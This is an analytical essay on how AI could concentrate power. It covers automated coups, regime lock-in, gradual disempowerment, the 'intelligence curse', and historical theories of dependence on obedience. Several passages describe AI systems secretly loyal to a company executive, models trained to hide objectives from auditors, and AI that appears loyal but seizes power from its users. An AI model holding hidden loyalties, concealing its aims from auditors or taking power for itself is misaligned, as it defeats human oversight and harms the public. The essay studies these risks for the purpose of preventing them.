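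A plot that needs many people is more likely to fail. Suppose it needs 100, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody talks is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With ten people it is about 82%. Real plotters influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a smaller plot still has fewer people who could expose it.

The Forethought researchers identify three risk factors. The most straightforward is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of their scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but doesn't settle which comes first if they conflict. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. The head of state is the commander-in-chief, so his demand for obedience sounds reasonable, and many generals would be reluctant to trust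 a robot that judged the law for itself. According to Forethought, human operators of military AI now make the legal judgements, so the problem becomes serious once armies remove the operators.

An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone other than the ministry or army it appears to serve, most likely a senior executive of the company that made it. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, this loyalty could pass from one generation to the next with few people knowing. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought called this deception basic and easy to discover.

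How easily investigators can discover a hidden objective depends on what they can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

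The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people control capabilities that everyone else lacks. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, nearly five times as many as the average American worker, and its owner can run many copies at once. Forethought estimates that by 2030 one AI project might control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers. The world has about 20 million full-time workers in research and development, so the estimates run from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times its size. Even if each AI were more skilled than a person, as the researchers expect, the range is too wide to be much help in judging how large the advantage would be.

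These risk factors can reinforce one another. For example, an executive with sole access to the best AI might be able to hide a loyalty so well that auditors with weaker tools couldn't find it.

### What a refusal can achieve

On 20 October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding Nixon's tape recordings in the Watergate investigation. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, next in line, then dismissed Cox. Forethought cites this episode, known as the Saturday Night Massacre, as an example of officials checking power by refusing to comply.

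Nixon still had the special prosecutor fired that evening, but the two refusals mattered because they showed the whole country that senior officials would rather lose their jobs than obey. Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor, who won access to the tapes in the Supreme Court, and Nixon resigned the following August. If obedient software had carried out the order, there would have been no resignations for the public to see.

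Officials can also obstruct an order more quietly, by asking for it in writing or taking three weeks over a job that needs one. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. AI companies and legislatures may struggle to provide the same check. Companies often can't see how a government uses their models, because many contracts forbid them to keep the data, and legislatures often lack the necessary access and expertise. Human officials sometimes obstruct good policies and obey terrible orders, but they can act before courts and legislatures know that anything is wrong.

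### Why such control might last

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two thirds of them, while popular uprisings removed only about one in ten. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI could take over the work of the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials that rulers have had to rely on. If so, it would protect dictators from the most common cause of their downfall.

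Surveillance and enforcement would need fewer people too. Even in Xinjiang, the surveillance software depended on police to make the arrests. If a government had robots that could make arrests, it would not have to worry about its police changing sides.

Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow eventually dies. The economist Bryan Caplan considered this a major weakness of totalitarian regimes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. After Stalin and Mao died, less fervent successors relaxed the systems they inherited. Caplan also thought that comparison with freer and richer countries weakens such regimes, so he worried about a world government, which would have no other countries to be compared with. But North Korea's regime has survived two successions from father to son without AI.

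Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), explain how AI could solve the problem of succession. A ruler's instructions could survive as digital data, in many copies that computers regularly compare and repair. Suppose each of three copies has a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point before the next check. A majority vote gives the wrong result only if at least two copies have an error at the same point, and the chance of that is about three in a million. More copies and more frequent checks would reduce that chance.

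Preserving a text doesn't preserve its meaning, as two centuries of argument about the American constitution show. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose that a regime could preserve the AI systems that interpret its instructions. When a new question arose, officials or other AI systems could restart an original copy and ask it. They conclude that institutions based on AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This is a claim about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues chosen goals and that no outside power is strong enough to disrupt the regime.

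An outside power might be too weak if one country's economy outgrew all the others combined. To use invented figures, a country that started with half the world's output and grew by 30% a year, while the rest grew by 3%, would produce 99% of it after about 20 years. 80,000 Hours lists several obstacles to this, including the trade the country would have to give up and the difficulty of keeping its technology from spreading. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a monopoly for 20 years would require a drastic change.

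### Would permanent rulers have to be cruel?

A ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor newspapers or torture dissidents, since autocrats do these things partly to protect themselves. He might also let everyone share in the wealth that AI produced. The 80,000 Hours profile treats these as real possibilities, but not very reassuring ones. People willing to seize power may well have other bad traits. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in under four years. And a ruler who needed nobody's support would face no consequences if he stopped being generous.

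Even kind rulers would make mistakes that nobody else could correct. The profile uses the example of a world in which the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Many Romans thought of themselves as decent people and saw nothing wrong with owning slaves. Present rulers presumably have blind spots too, so it would be dangerous to give any of them permanent control.

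### How likely is it?

Davidson estimated the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). He put it at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which rebroadcast the conversation. He was thinking of the United States, and guessed that existing political trends without AI would imply a risk of perhaps 2%. The 10% estimate assumed that AI would keep improving quickly while AI companies and the president remained poorly constrained. It includes coups in which the plotters soon lose power.

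Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He thought this was far less likely if the number of independent countries didn't fall.

80,000 Hours gives no overall probability of extreme concentration of power, but calls it "high enough to be very concerning". It cites a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus for one of the conditions that would make an automated coup possible. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that by 2030 a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon, with no human involved in its decisions. An army could have a few such weapons and still be far from replacing its soldiers.

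All of these probabilities are personal judgements, because no AI-enabled coup has happened from which to calculate a frequency. People who find a danger plausible are also more likely to spend years studying it, so specialists' estimates may be too high. Even forecasts of the technology change with the wording of the question. In a survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

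The estimates can't sensibly be averaged because they concern different events. The survey by Saeri and colleagues, for example, included large financial losses in its definition of catastrophe. Davidson's figure is useful mainly because he compares it with a figure for the risk without AI. Anyone who doubts that AI will be able to replace soldiers and officials within 30 years should expect a smaller difference between the two figures.

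### Rival developers

Several companies train AI of similar strength, and the lead changes every few weeks. If someone at one company tried to seize power, rivals could use their own models to help detect a hidden loyalty in that company's AI or defend against an attack. This is a good reason to doubt that any one executive could soon take over a country.

The objection is less reassuring about a head of state. A president whose army consisted of obedient robots could use them against his own parliament, even if another country or company had slightly better AI. Since the frontier developers are all American, the US government could also pressure all of them or merge them into a single project. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, one developer might also gain a large lead over the rest. But the objection remains strong as long as that doesn't happen and governments buy from several independent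 suppliers.

### Physical force

Plotters eventually have to control buildings and streets, which software can't do alone, but some past coups have needed few soldiers. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups can succeed if the rest of the army stands aside because it is afraid, confused or convinced that the plotters have already won.

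These cases come from countries with fragile institutions, and coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. The profile also mentions 150 soldiers who overthrew Gabon's president in the 1960s, but French troops restored him within two days. A small force can surprise a government, but it usually needs many more people to keep power.

Robots could eventually supply the additional force. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to under $1. The robots would still have to match soldiers at difficult physical work, and an army would have to buy many of them. Until then, a leader could use AI to weaken courts and opponents by formally legal means, which requires much less force.

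### Institutions that resist

Courts, legislatures, journalists and voters all have a strong interest in stopping a small group from taking over. So do most powerful people, who would probably end up outside that group. South Korea's legislature showed how quickly such opponents can act. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law.

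But the members needed help. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the members' quick vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who performed their duties passively. Robots would not have hesitated unless someone had trained them to. South Korea is therefore good evidence that democratic institutions can defeat a coup, but only while people do most of the work of carrying it out.

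A gradual seizure of power would make it harder for institutions to tell when to act. An elected leader might replace officials with loyal AI one department at a time, justifying each step as a way to save money. Opponents would have more time to organise, but they might disagree for years about whether the leader was seizing power.

### AI that its masters can't control

Would-be dictators might be afraid to use AI that could turn on them. If the AI were obviously unreliable, many would probably decide not to use it, and armies might not buy it. The danger of AI seizing power for itself would then offer some protection against people who wanted to use it to seize power.

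This protection disappears if the AI is unreliable but seems loyal. Forethought suggests that plotters might stage a successful coup with such a system and then lose power to it. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a small group could rule forever, but it doesn't make the attempt harmless. It also raises a problem for safety researchers, because methods for making AI follow instructions more reliably would help a would-be dictator as well as an honest government.

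### An event without a precedent

Nobody has ever taken over a country by replacing its soldiers and officials with machines. By Forethought's count, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and all relied on people. Predictions that a new technology will fundamentally change politics have also often been wrong. Some writers expected radio, and later the internet, to make dictatorship impossible.

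Davidson and his co-authors can reply that history is a poor guide because rulers have always needed people, and their argument is about what happens when they no longer do. This is fair, but it means that no past event could count strongly against their argument. Their case is more convincing where people can check its steps as they happen. Governments and researchers can find out whether armies are removing human operators from weapons, how many people have to approve an order, and whether developers keep much stronger models for a few insiders. If armies still needed large numbers of soldiers who could refuse to fire on their own parliament, the most alarming coup scenarios would remain out of reach, however capable the software became.

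## Could most people lose influence without anyone seizing power?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how most people could lose their influence without anyone seizing power. Companies, governments and individuals would hand one task after another to AI because it was better or cheaper. After enough of these decisions, people's wishes would have little effect on what happened. Nobody would have to intend this, so there might be no plotters to stop, as there would be in a coup. The AI also wouldn't have to improve suddenly or turn on its users.

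### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. A government that let an epidemic spread through the workforce would soon collect less tax, so it has a reason to prevent one even if its ministers don't care about the sick. This second protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

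The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. AI replaces people in jobs, decisions, art and even companionship.
2. Economies, cultures and states then depend less on people, so strikes, purchases and votes have less effect on them.
3. Each system drifts towards what it already rewards, such as profit or attention, even where that is bad for people.
4. Drift in one system makes it harder for the others to correct it.
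5. People eventually can't command resources or influence outcomes, and can't recover the ability to do so.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and workers receive about 60% of GDP. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If wages mostly disappeared, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to sell chips, land and electricity to one another. A company whose managers checked every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up. A student who thinks AI will soon read X-rays may decide not to become a radiologist, and the resulting shortage gives hospitals another reason to buy the AI.

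Culture has a weaker safeguard. Harmful ideas can spread, but those that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of what people read, an idea could thrive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its replies, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models, some of which can now easily imitate it. Sydney did little harm. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical response, accepts the general point about culture.

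States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could make the law harder to use. If AI drafted and interpreted legislation too complicated for people to follow, a citizen would need another AI system to find out what her rights were.

Using one of these systems to correct another may not preserve people's influence. For example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would relieve poverty, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Harm can also spread from one system to another through influence, as when tobacco companies spent their profits on lobbying and advertising.

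People could be disempowered to different degrees. In the milder case, they get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the extreme case, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. The extreme case is much less certain, because governments would have to let it happen while people were visibly going without food or heating. The milder case wouldn't give such an obvious warning.

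Estimates of the danger differ widely. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Both men are giving personal judgements, and about different events.

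### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues more narrowly that governments and companies invest in people mainly because people bring in revenue or can threaten those in power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Software companies offered free meals and laundry because they were competing for programmers.

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it depends less on taxpayers. Its rulers may build the roads that take the oil to port and neglect everything else. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to have a similar but stronger effect. Oil eventually runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and the oil business still needs workers. Sufficiently capable AI and robots would remove both reasons to invest in people.

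Drago and Laine argue that a job isn't safe just because people want a human to do it, since somebody also has to pay the worker. Most parents, for example, would choose a human teacher for their children. But if the parents have no wages and the state gains nothing from educated workers, the school may close even though everyone would like it to stay open.

### What oil has done to governments

Oil income hasn't had the same effect everywhere. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes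 taxing the use of AI, says most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty, but that claim is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan faced a serious rebellion when he came to power, so he had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but think AI would make it less relevant, since a ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would have less to fear from a revolt.

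Broader studies have reached different conclusions about whether oil weakens democracy. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. He also linked petroleum to violent conflict in poorer countries under certain conditions.

Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenge the claim that oil makes countries less democratic. Suppose a dictator had frightened away every other industry before anyone found oil in his country. Comparing it with other countries would link oil to a lack of democracy, though the oil hadn't caused the dictatorship. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, and did not find that countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on oil or minerals.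 The version published in 2011 used data from 1800 to 2006, according to a reply by Andersen and Ross.

Such a long period could hide a more recent effect. Foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries until governments nationalised much of it in the 1970s. In his 2012 book *The Oil Curse*, Ross argues that oil began to harm democracy only after about 1980. If he is right, the harm depends on rulers receiving the money. That would matter for AI too, because most countries have no frontier developer to tax. Their workers could lose income to AI while the profits went to companies in the United States.

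Norway is the best evidence that a state can rely partly on oil revenue and still serve its people. About 30% of its government's revenue comes from oil, and its oil fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. But when Norway found oil, it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, reliable courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. This is encouraging for established democracies, but Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources and needs its people to work, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state barely needs them.

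In the Gulf states, too, how well people are treated depends on more than whether they are needed. In Qatar, foreigners make up almost nine in ten residents and do nearly all the private-sector work, but they have little power because employers can replace them and the state can deport them. Citizens receive free schooling and health care even though the economy depends much less on their labour. They live comfortably but have little say in who governs them, much as people would in the milder form of disempowerment.

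### A budget with fewer taxpayers

A hypothetical budget shows how a government's financial incentives could change. Suppose a state collects 100 units of revenue, 80 from taxes on workers and 20 from taxes on companies. Spending 5 units on schools and clinics would raise workers' taxable income by 10%, while spending the same amount on power stations for data centres would raise companies' taxable profits by 10%. Now suppose AI takes over much of the work, so that workers provide 20 units of revenue and companies provide 80.

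| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from workers | 80 | 20 |
| Revenue from companies | 20 | 80 |
| Additional revenue from 5 units spent on schools and clinics | 8 | 2 |
| Additional revenue from 5 units spent on power stations | 2 | 8 |

At first, the schools and clinics earn the state a surplus of 3 units, while the power stations lose 3. Later the results reverse. A finance minister who cared only about revenue would then move money from schools and clinics to power stations, without any ill will towards children or patients.

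This result requires workers' income to fall, not just their share of revenue. If total revenue grew to 400 units and workers still paid 80, schools and clinics would still bring in 8 units for every 5 spent. But workers would have less leverage, because refusing to pay tax would cost the state 20% of its revenue instead of 80%. The power stations would bring in 32 units, so ministers might well build them first.

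*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how economic growth from AI could let governments collect more revenue without raising tax rates and spend it on public goods. The extra revenue would make schools easier to afford, but it wouldn't restore the government's financial reason to pay for them.

Governments already spend a lot on people who will never pay it back. Retired people get pensions and expensive medical care partly because they vote in large numbers. A party that closed the schools would probably lose the next election, even if the closures balanced the budget.

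Law can protect people too. In 2010 Germany's constitutional court held that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum standard of living, and it ordered the legislature to recalculate benefits for people without enough income. The judges didn't ask whether claimants would ever repay the cost through taxes. Public morality can also protect people. Hospices bring in almost no revenue, but few people would accept closing them for that reason.

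Because of these protections, a change in the budget wouldn't by itself lead governments to abandon people. But the protections developed in societies where most adults were workers and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. 80,000 Hours adds that AI could change society so quickly that elections held every few years would have little effect. Court rulings also protect people only if the government obeys them.

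### When separate harms make one another worse

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, argues that AI may cause several separate harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality. On this view, the harms may interact and together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and the combined damage may cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

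For example, a cyberattack might close a hospital for a day while false reports sent patients to another one that was already full. Each problem would be worse because of the other. Bales is most concerned with harms that weaken a society's ability to deal with further harms, and he describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which makes it harder to govern.
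- Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in Britain's hospitals.
- Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation stops people agreeing on what is wrong.

Bales thinks a society in this condition could end in extreme concentration of power, or in AI making most important decisions without effective human control. Such a society would also be less able to stop AI systems that tried to seize power. His model applies to a future that begins much like the present, because he doesn't start by assuming that one country or company dominates the world, or that AI changes the world too fast for people to follow.

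The following example is invented and is not a forecast, but it shows how one such chain might run through work, home, school and politics. An insurer closes its claims office in a small town and gives the work to AI. A mother who worked there takes night shifts in a warehouse, and her teenage son spends his evenings talking to a chatbot. The town collects less tax, so his school replaces its mathematics tutors with a cheap app that gives him the answers. At 18 he reads online that the council has secretly sold the school's playing fields. He can't tell whether it is true, concludes that all politicians are crooks, and doesn't vote. As turnout falls in his part of town, the council spends its money elsewhere and cancels a retraining course that might have helped his mother find a better job.

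Of the links in this chain, the school app has the strongest evidence, because one experiment found that easy answers harmed learning. The evidence is weaker for AI's effects on hiring and loneliness, and nobody has yet tested whether classroom AI makes pupils withdraw from politics later.

A long chain can also break at many points. If each of four links had an independent, even chance of holding, all four would hold only one time in 16. A grandmother at home in the evenings might be enough to break this one. But a society contains many possible chains, and losing the mother's old job would be a harm even if nothing else followed.

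Bales deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, much as NASA studies ways a space mission might fail. He claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, and acknowledges that harms can also lead to corrections, for example if a dramatic accident persuades governments to regulate AI more carefully. California's Adam's Law, which followed a teenager's death, is one such correction. The model helps identify combinations of harms that deserve attention, but it can't show whether they are more likely to grow or to provoke a remedy.

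### Who would have the power?

If people lose influence to the owners of a few AI companies, power becomes more concentrated. But influence could also pass to AI systems, or to nobody. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual concern about a small group of people seizing power overlooks these possibilities. Suppose every bank lets AI manage its lending, and the systems respond to one another by refusing loans to small farms. Thousands of farmers might lose their land and their influence without anyone gaining power over them, since no banker would have chosen this outcome or be able to reverse it alone.

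Power isn't concentrated in fewer hands in that case. The outcome could still be as bad for the farmers, and harder to put right, because there would be no oligarch to remove. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1, where 0 means that people have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. It notes that this measure doesn't show how the influence is divided among people. A complete account would need to measure both how much influence people have altogether and how evenly they share it.

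*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that a gradual loss of influence is a separate danger. It argues that the convincing scenarios depend either on AI that doesn't do what people want or on a few people gaining power over the rest. If AI reliably serves its owners, they should be able to notice that they are losing control and change its instructions. Otherwise, the main problem is the AI's behaviour.

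This objection is strong, but competition partly answers it. Suppose the head of a shipping company wants to approve every large contract herself, while her rivals let AI close deals in seconds. Her AI might obey her perfectly, but she would lose customers whenever she used her authority. She could keep her title and her shares while competition determined most of the company's decisions. All the companies might prefer to keep people in charge, but they would have to agree to slow down together and trust one another to comply.

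Formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the King doesn't decide what it collects. But English kings noticed when they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. That history is a reason to expect that powerful people would fight openly before giving up control to machines.

### Would votes and property protect people?

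People who own property don't need a job to have an income, and many retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, everyone could benefit from automation, but most people own very little capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that the ability to work is naturally spread out because each person has only one brain, whereas one person can own any number of data centres. It predicts that without redistribution, a narrow group will capture most of the gains.

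Redistribution could work even if the government did it badly. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a world in which AI greatly increases output but halves what ordinary households consume. It finds that grossly inefficient transfers could turn that 50% loss into a 250% gain if output grew enough. To use invented figures, if a group of households went from consuming 100 units to 50 while AI owners consumed 10,000, a 10% tax on the owners would raise 1,000 units. Even if 70% of this were wasted, 300 units would reach the households, which could then consume 350.

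The model gives good reason to think that AI needn't make people poor. But it assumes a government willing to tax the owners, and it gives households no way to make a later government continue the tax. *Position* therefore proposes introducing a tax on AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. People could also insist on owning shares instead of receiving payments, though a government would still have to enforce their ownership. Someone who lived entirely on shares and lost them would also have no wage to start again from, unlike a worker who loses her savings.

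Owning something valuable doesn't guarantee lasting influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and gradually lost power to manufacturers. People who own today's most valuable assets might similarly lose influence if the economy comes to depend on other things. They could use their votes to make governments update the rules, which is one reason to think that votes and property depend on each other as protections.

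### AI that acts for individuals

AI could also represent people who can't keep up with faster and more complicated institutions. A tenant's AI might read every planning proposal, warn her about the one that affected her street and draft an objection before the deadline. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among their possible remedies. Delegates would be especially useful if officials and companies were already using AI, since a person without one would be at a serious disadvantage.

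However, good representation doesn't by itself give people leverage. Even an excellent lawyer can't get a pay rise for a worker whose employer no longer needs her, unless a law entitles her to one. AI delegates would therefore help most where people still had rights to enforce, votes to cast or something to sell. The delegates would also have to serve their users faithfully. A tenant whose AI came from a company that also worked for her landlord would have good reason to worry about its advice.

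### Would people notice and resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment allow changes to reinforce one another but neglect the conflict that could slow or reverse them. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise.

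He also doubts that the process would go the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. A country where people kept their influence could set an example for others. This is a reasonable challenge to the claim that disempowerment would be global and permanent, though Kulveit and colleagues worry that such a country would fall behind economically and come under pressure to change course.

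Resistance is already visible in unions' agreements on AI and in voters' unease about it. But people can recognize a problem and still fail to solve it, as the machine breakers did when factory owners kept their machines. Jedlička himself thinks resistance might produce serious conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside. He calls a sudden social break of this kind, brought on by the expectation of advanced AI, a "social singularity". His argument is a reason to think a quiet slide into powerlessness is less likely, but it doesn't show that the outcome will be good.

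Some losses are also easier to notice than others. Residents of a town know when its largest employer closes, but they may not know that AI now effectively decides which local businesses get loans if a human manager still signs the letters. Existing statistics would show falling wages, but they might not show a loss of influence among people whose incomes were rising. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want researchers to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much popular culture people still create, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand. They also want to measure how much elections and other democratic procedures still influence policy.

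## Is this a new danger or an old one?

People feared concentrated power long before computers, and most of the arguments about AI have older versions. But nearly all the older writers assumed that even the most powerful people need others to work, fight and keep records for them. Whether AI is a new danger depends mostly on whether that remains true.

### Older worries about government and industry

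James Madison wrote *Federalist 47*, *48* and *51* in 1788 to defend the proposed American constitution. In them he called the gathering of legislative, executive and judicial powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", whether the rulers were kings or elected. He thought written prohibitions, which he called "parchment barriers", had worked badly in the American states, so he wanted to give each branch its own powers and its members a personal motive to defend them. He argued, for example, that the president and the judges should not depend on the legislature for their pay. He considered these precautions auxiliary to the main control on a government, which was its dependence on the people.

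Writing about industry in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII complained that a small number of very rich men had laid a yoke little better than slavery on the mass of workers. He defended private property, but argued that a hungry man's agreement to a wage doesn't make it just, and that workers may form associations. His hope for peace between the classes rested on the premise that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". Anyone who expects full automation thinks capital will be able to do without labor.

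Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the US Supreme Court, described in *Other People's Money* (1914) how a few New York banks used the public's deposits to gain influence over the railways and manufacturers that borrowed from them. A congressional committee had found that people from five banks and trust companies held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. A banker on a railway's board could help steer the sale of its bonds to his own bank. Brandeis objected to the businesses' loss of independence as much as to the cost. The shareholdings and supply contracts that connect today's cloud companies, chip makers and AI developers raise a similar concern, although non-voting shares give less control than a board seat.

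### Why power ends up with a few

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels asked why a few people come to rule even in organisations committed to democracy. He studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats. Thousands of members can't edit a newspaper or negotiate with a minister together, so they appoint officials. The officials become better at the work than the members, control the party's money and newspapers, and come to rely on their salaries. The members are busy and often grateful, so they keep re-electing the officials.

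Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy, but it is only a tendency, since some organisations have resisted it. For decades, the American printers' union had two internal parties that regularly defeated each other in elections. AI could reduce the officials' advantage by explaining the accounts to any member who asked. It could also let leaders run the organisation without volunteers, whose help they would otherwise have to win.

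Romano Guardini, a priest and philosopher, thought the problem lay in people's character. They had gained power over nature faster than they had learned to take responsibility for it. In *The End of the Modern World* (1950) he wrote that contemporary man "has not been trained to use power well", a line that Leo XIV quotes in his encyclical. Rowlands says this diagnosis runs through the letter. Guardini may be right, but moral training alone would still leave a few people, however well trained, in charge of everyone else.

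In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit starts instead with the person who is dominated. He argues that a better master wouldn't make her free, so people need some control over anyone who could interfere with them. Pettit applies this test to employers and husbands as well as governments, and it fits an AI company without any change.

### Rulers who depend on obedience

Around 1550 a young Frenchman, Étienne de La Boétie, asked why so many people obey one tyrant who is often weaker than they are. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* he answered that they supply the tyrant's strength by paying, spying and fighting for him. They could bring him down without attacking him if they stopped serving. He thought they go on serving partly out of habit and partly because many of them profit. La Boétie imagined five or six favourites around the tyrant, 600 people who profit under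 them, and 6,000 more under those.

David Hume made a similar argument in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741). He wrote that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so every government rests on opinion. A sultan could force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he had to keep the good opinion of his own guards. A ruler can therefore do without the support of most people, but he still needs the support of a few thousand guards.

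Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, built a theory of politics on this idea. She used "power" to mean people's ability to act together, and contrasted it with violence, which relies on weapons. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but the weapons help only while soldiers are willing to use them. She observed that arms changed hands within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution. During the French unrest of 1968, President de Gaulle went to Germany to seek his generals' support and had to offer concessions. Arendt wrote that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

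She did not think withdrawing obedience always works. Gandhi's nonviolent movement succeeded against Britain, but she believed Stalin or Hitler would have responded with a massacre, presumably because enough of their men would have carried it out. A ruler's dependence on helpers protects people only if enough helpers are willing to refuse.

### The exception for robot soldiers

Arendt wrote that no government had ever relied on violence alone, and that even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers could change this, by removing the human factor completely and "conceivably" letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (Berkowitz, 2022) applies the passage to authoritarian regimes that might use AI and drones. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*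 takes it to mean that perfectly obedient robots could end rulers' basic dependence on their citizens' support.

Arendt's own wording is narrower, covering only a man who can destroy people by pushing a button. Elsewhere in the essay she insists that violence can never create power. A ruler also has to collect taxes and keep the water running, and robots that could only kill would not help with either. The argument about AI-enabled coups therefore depends on a wider exception than hers, in which machines replace clerks and engineers as well as soldiers.

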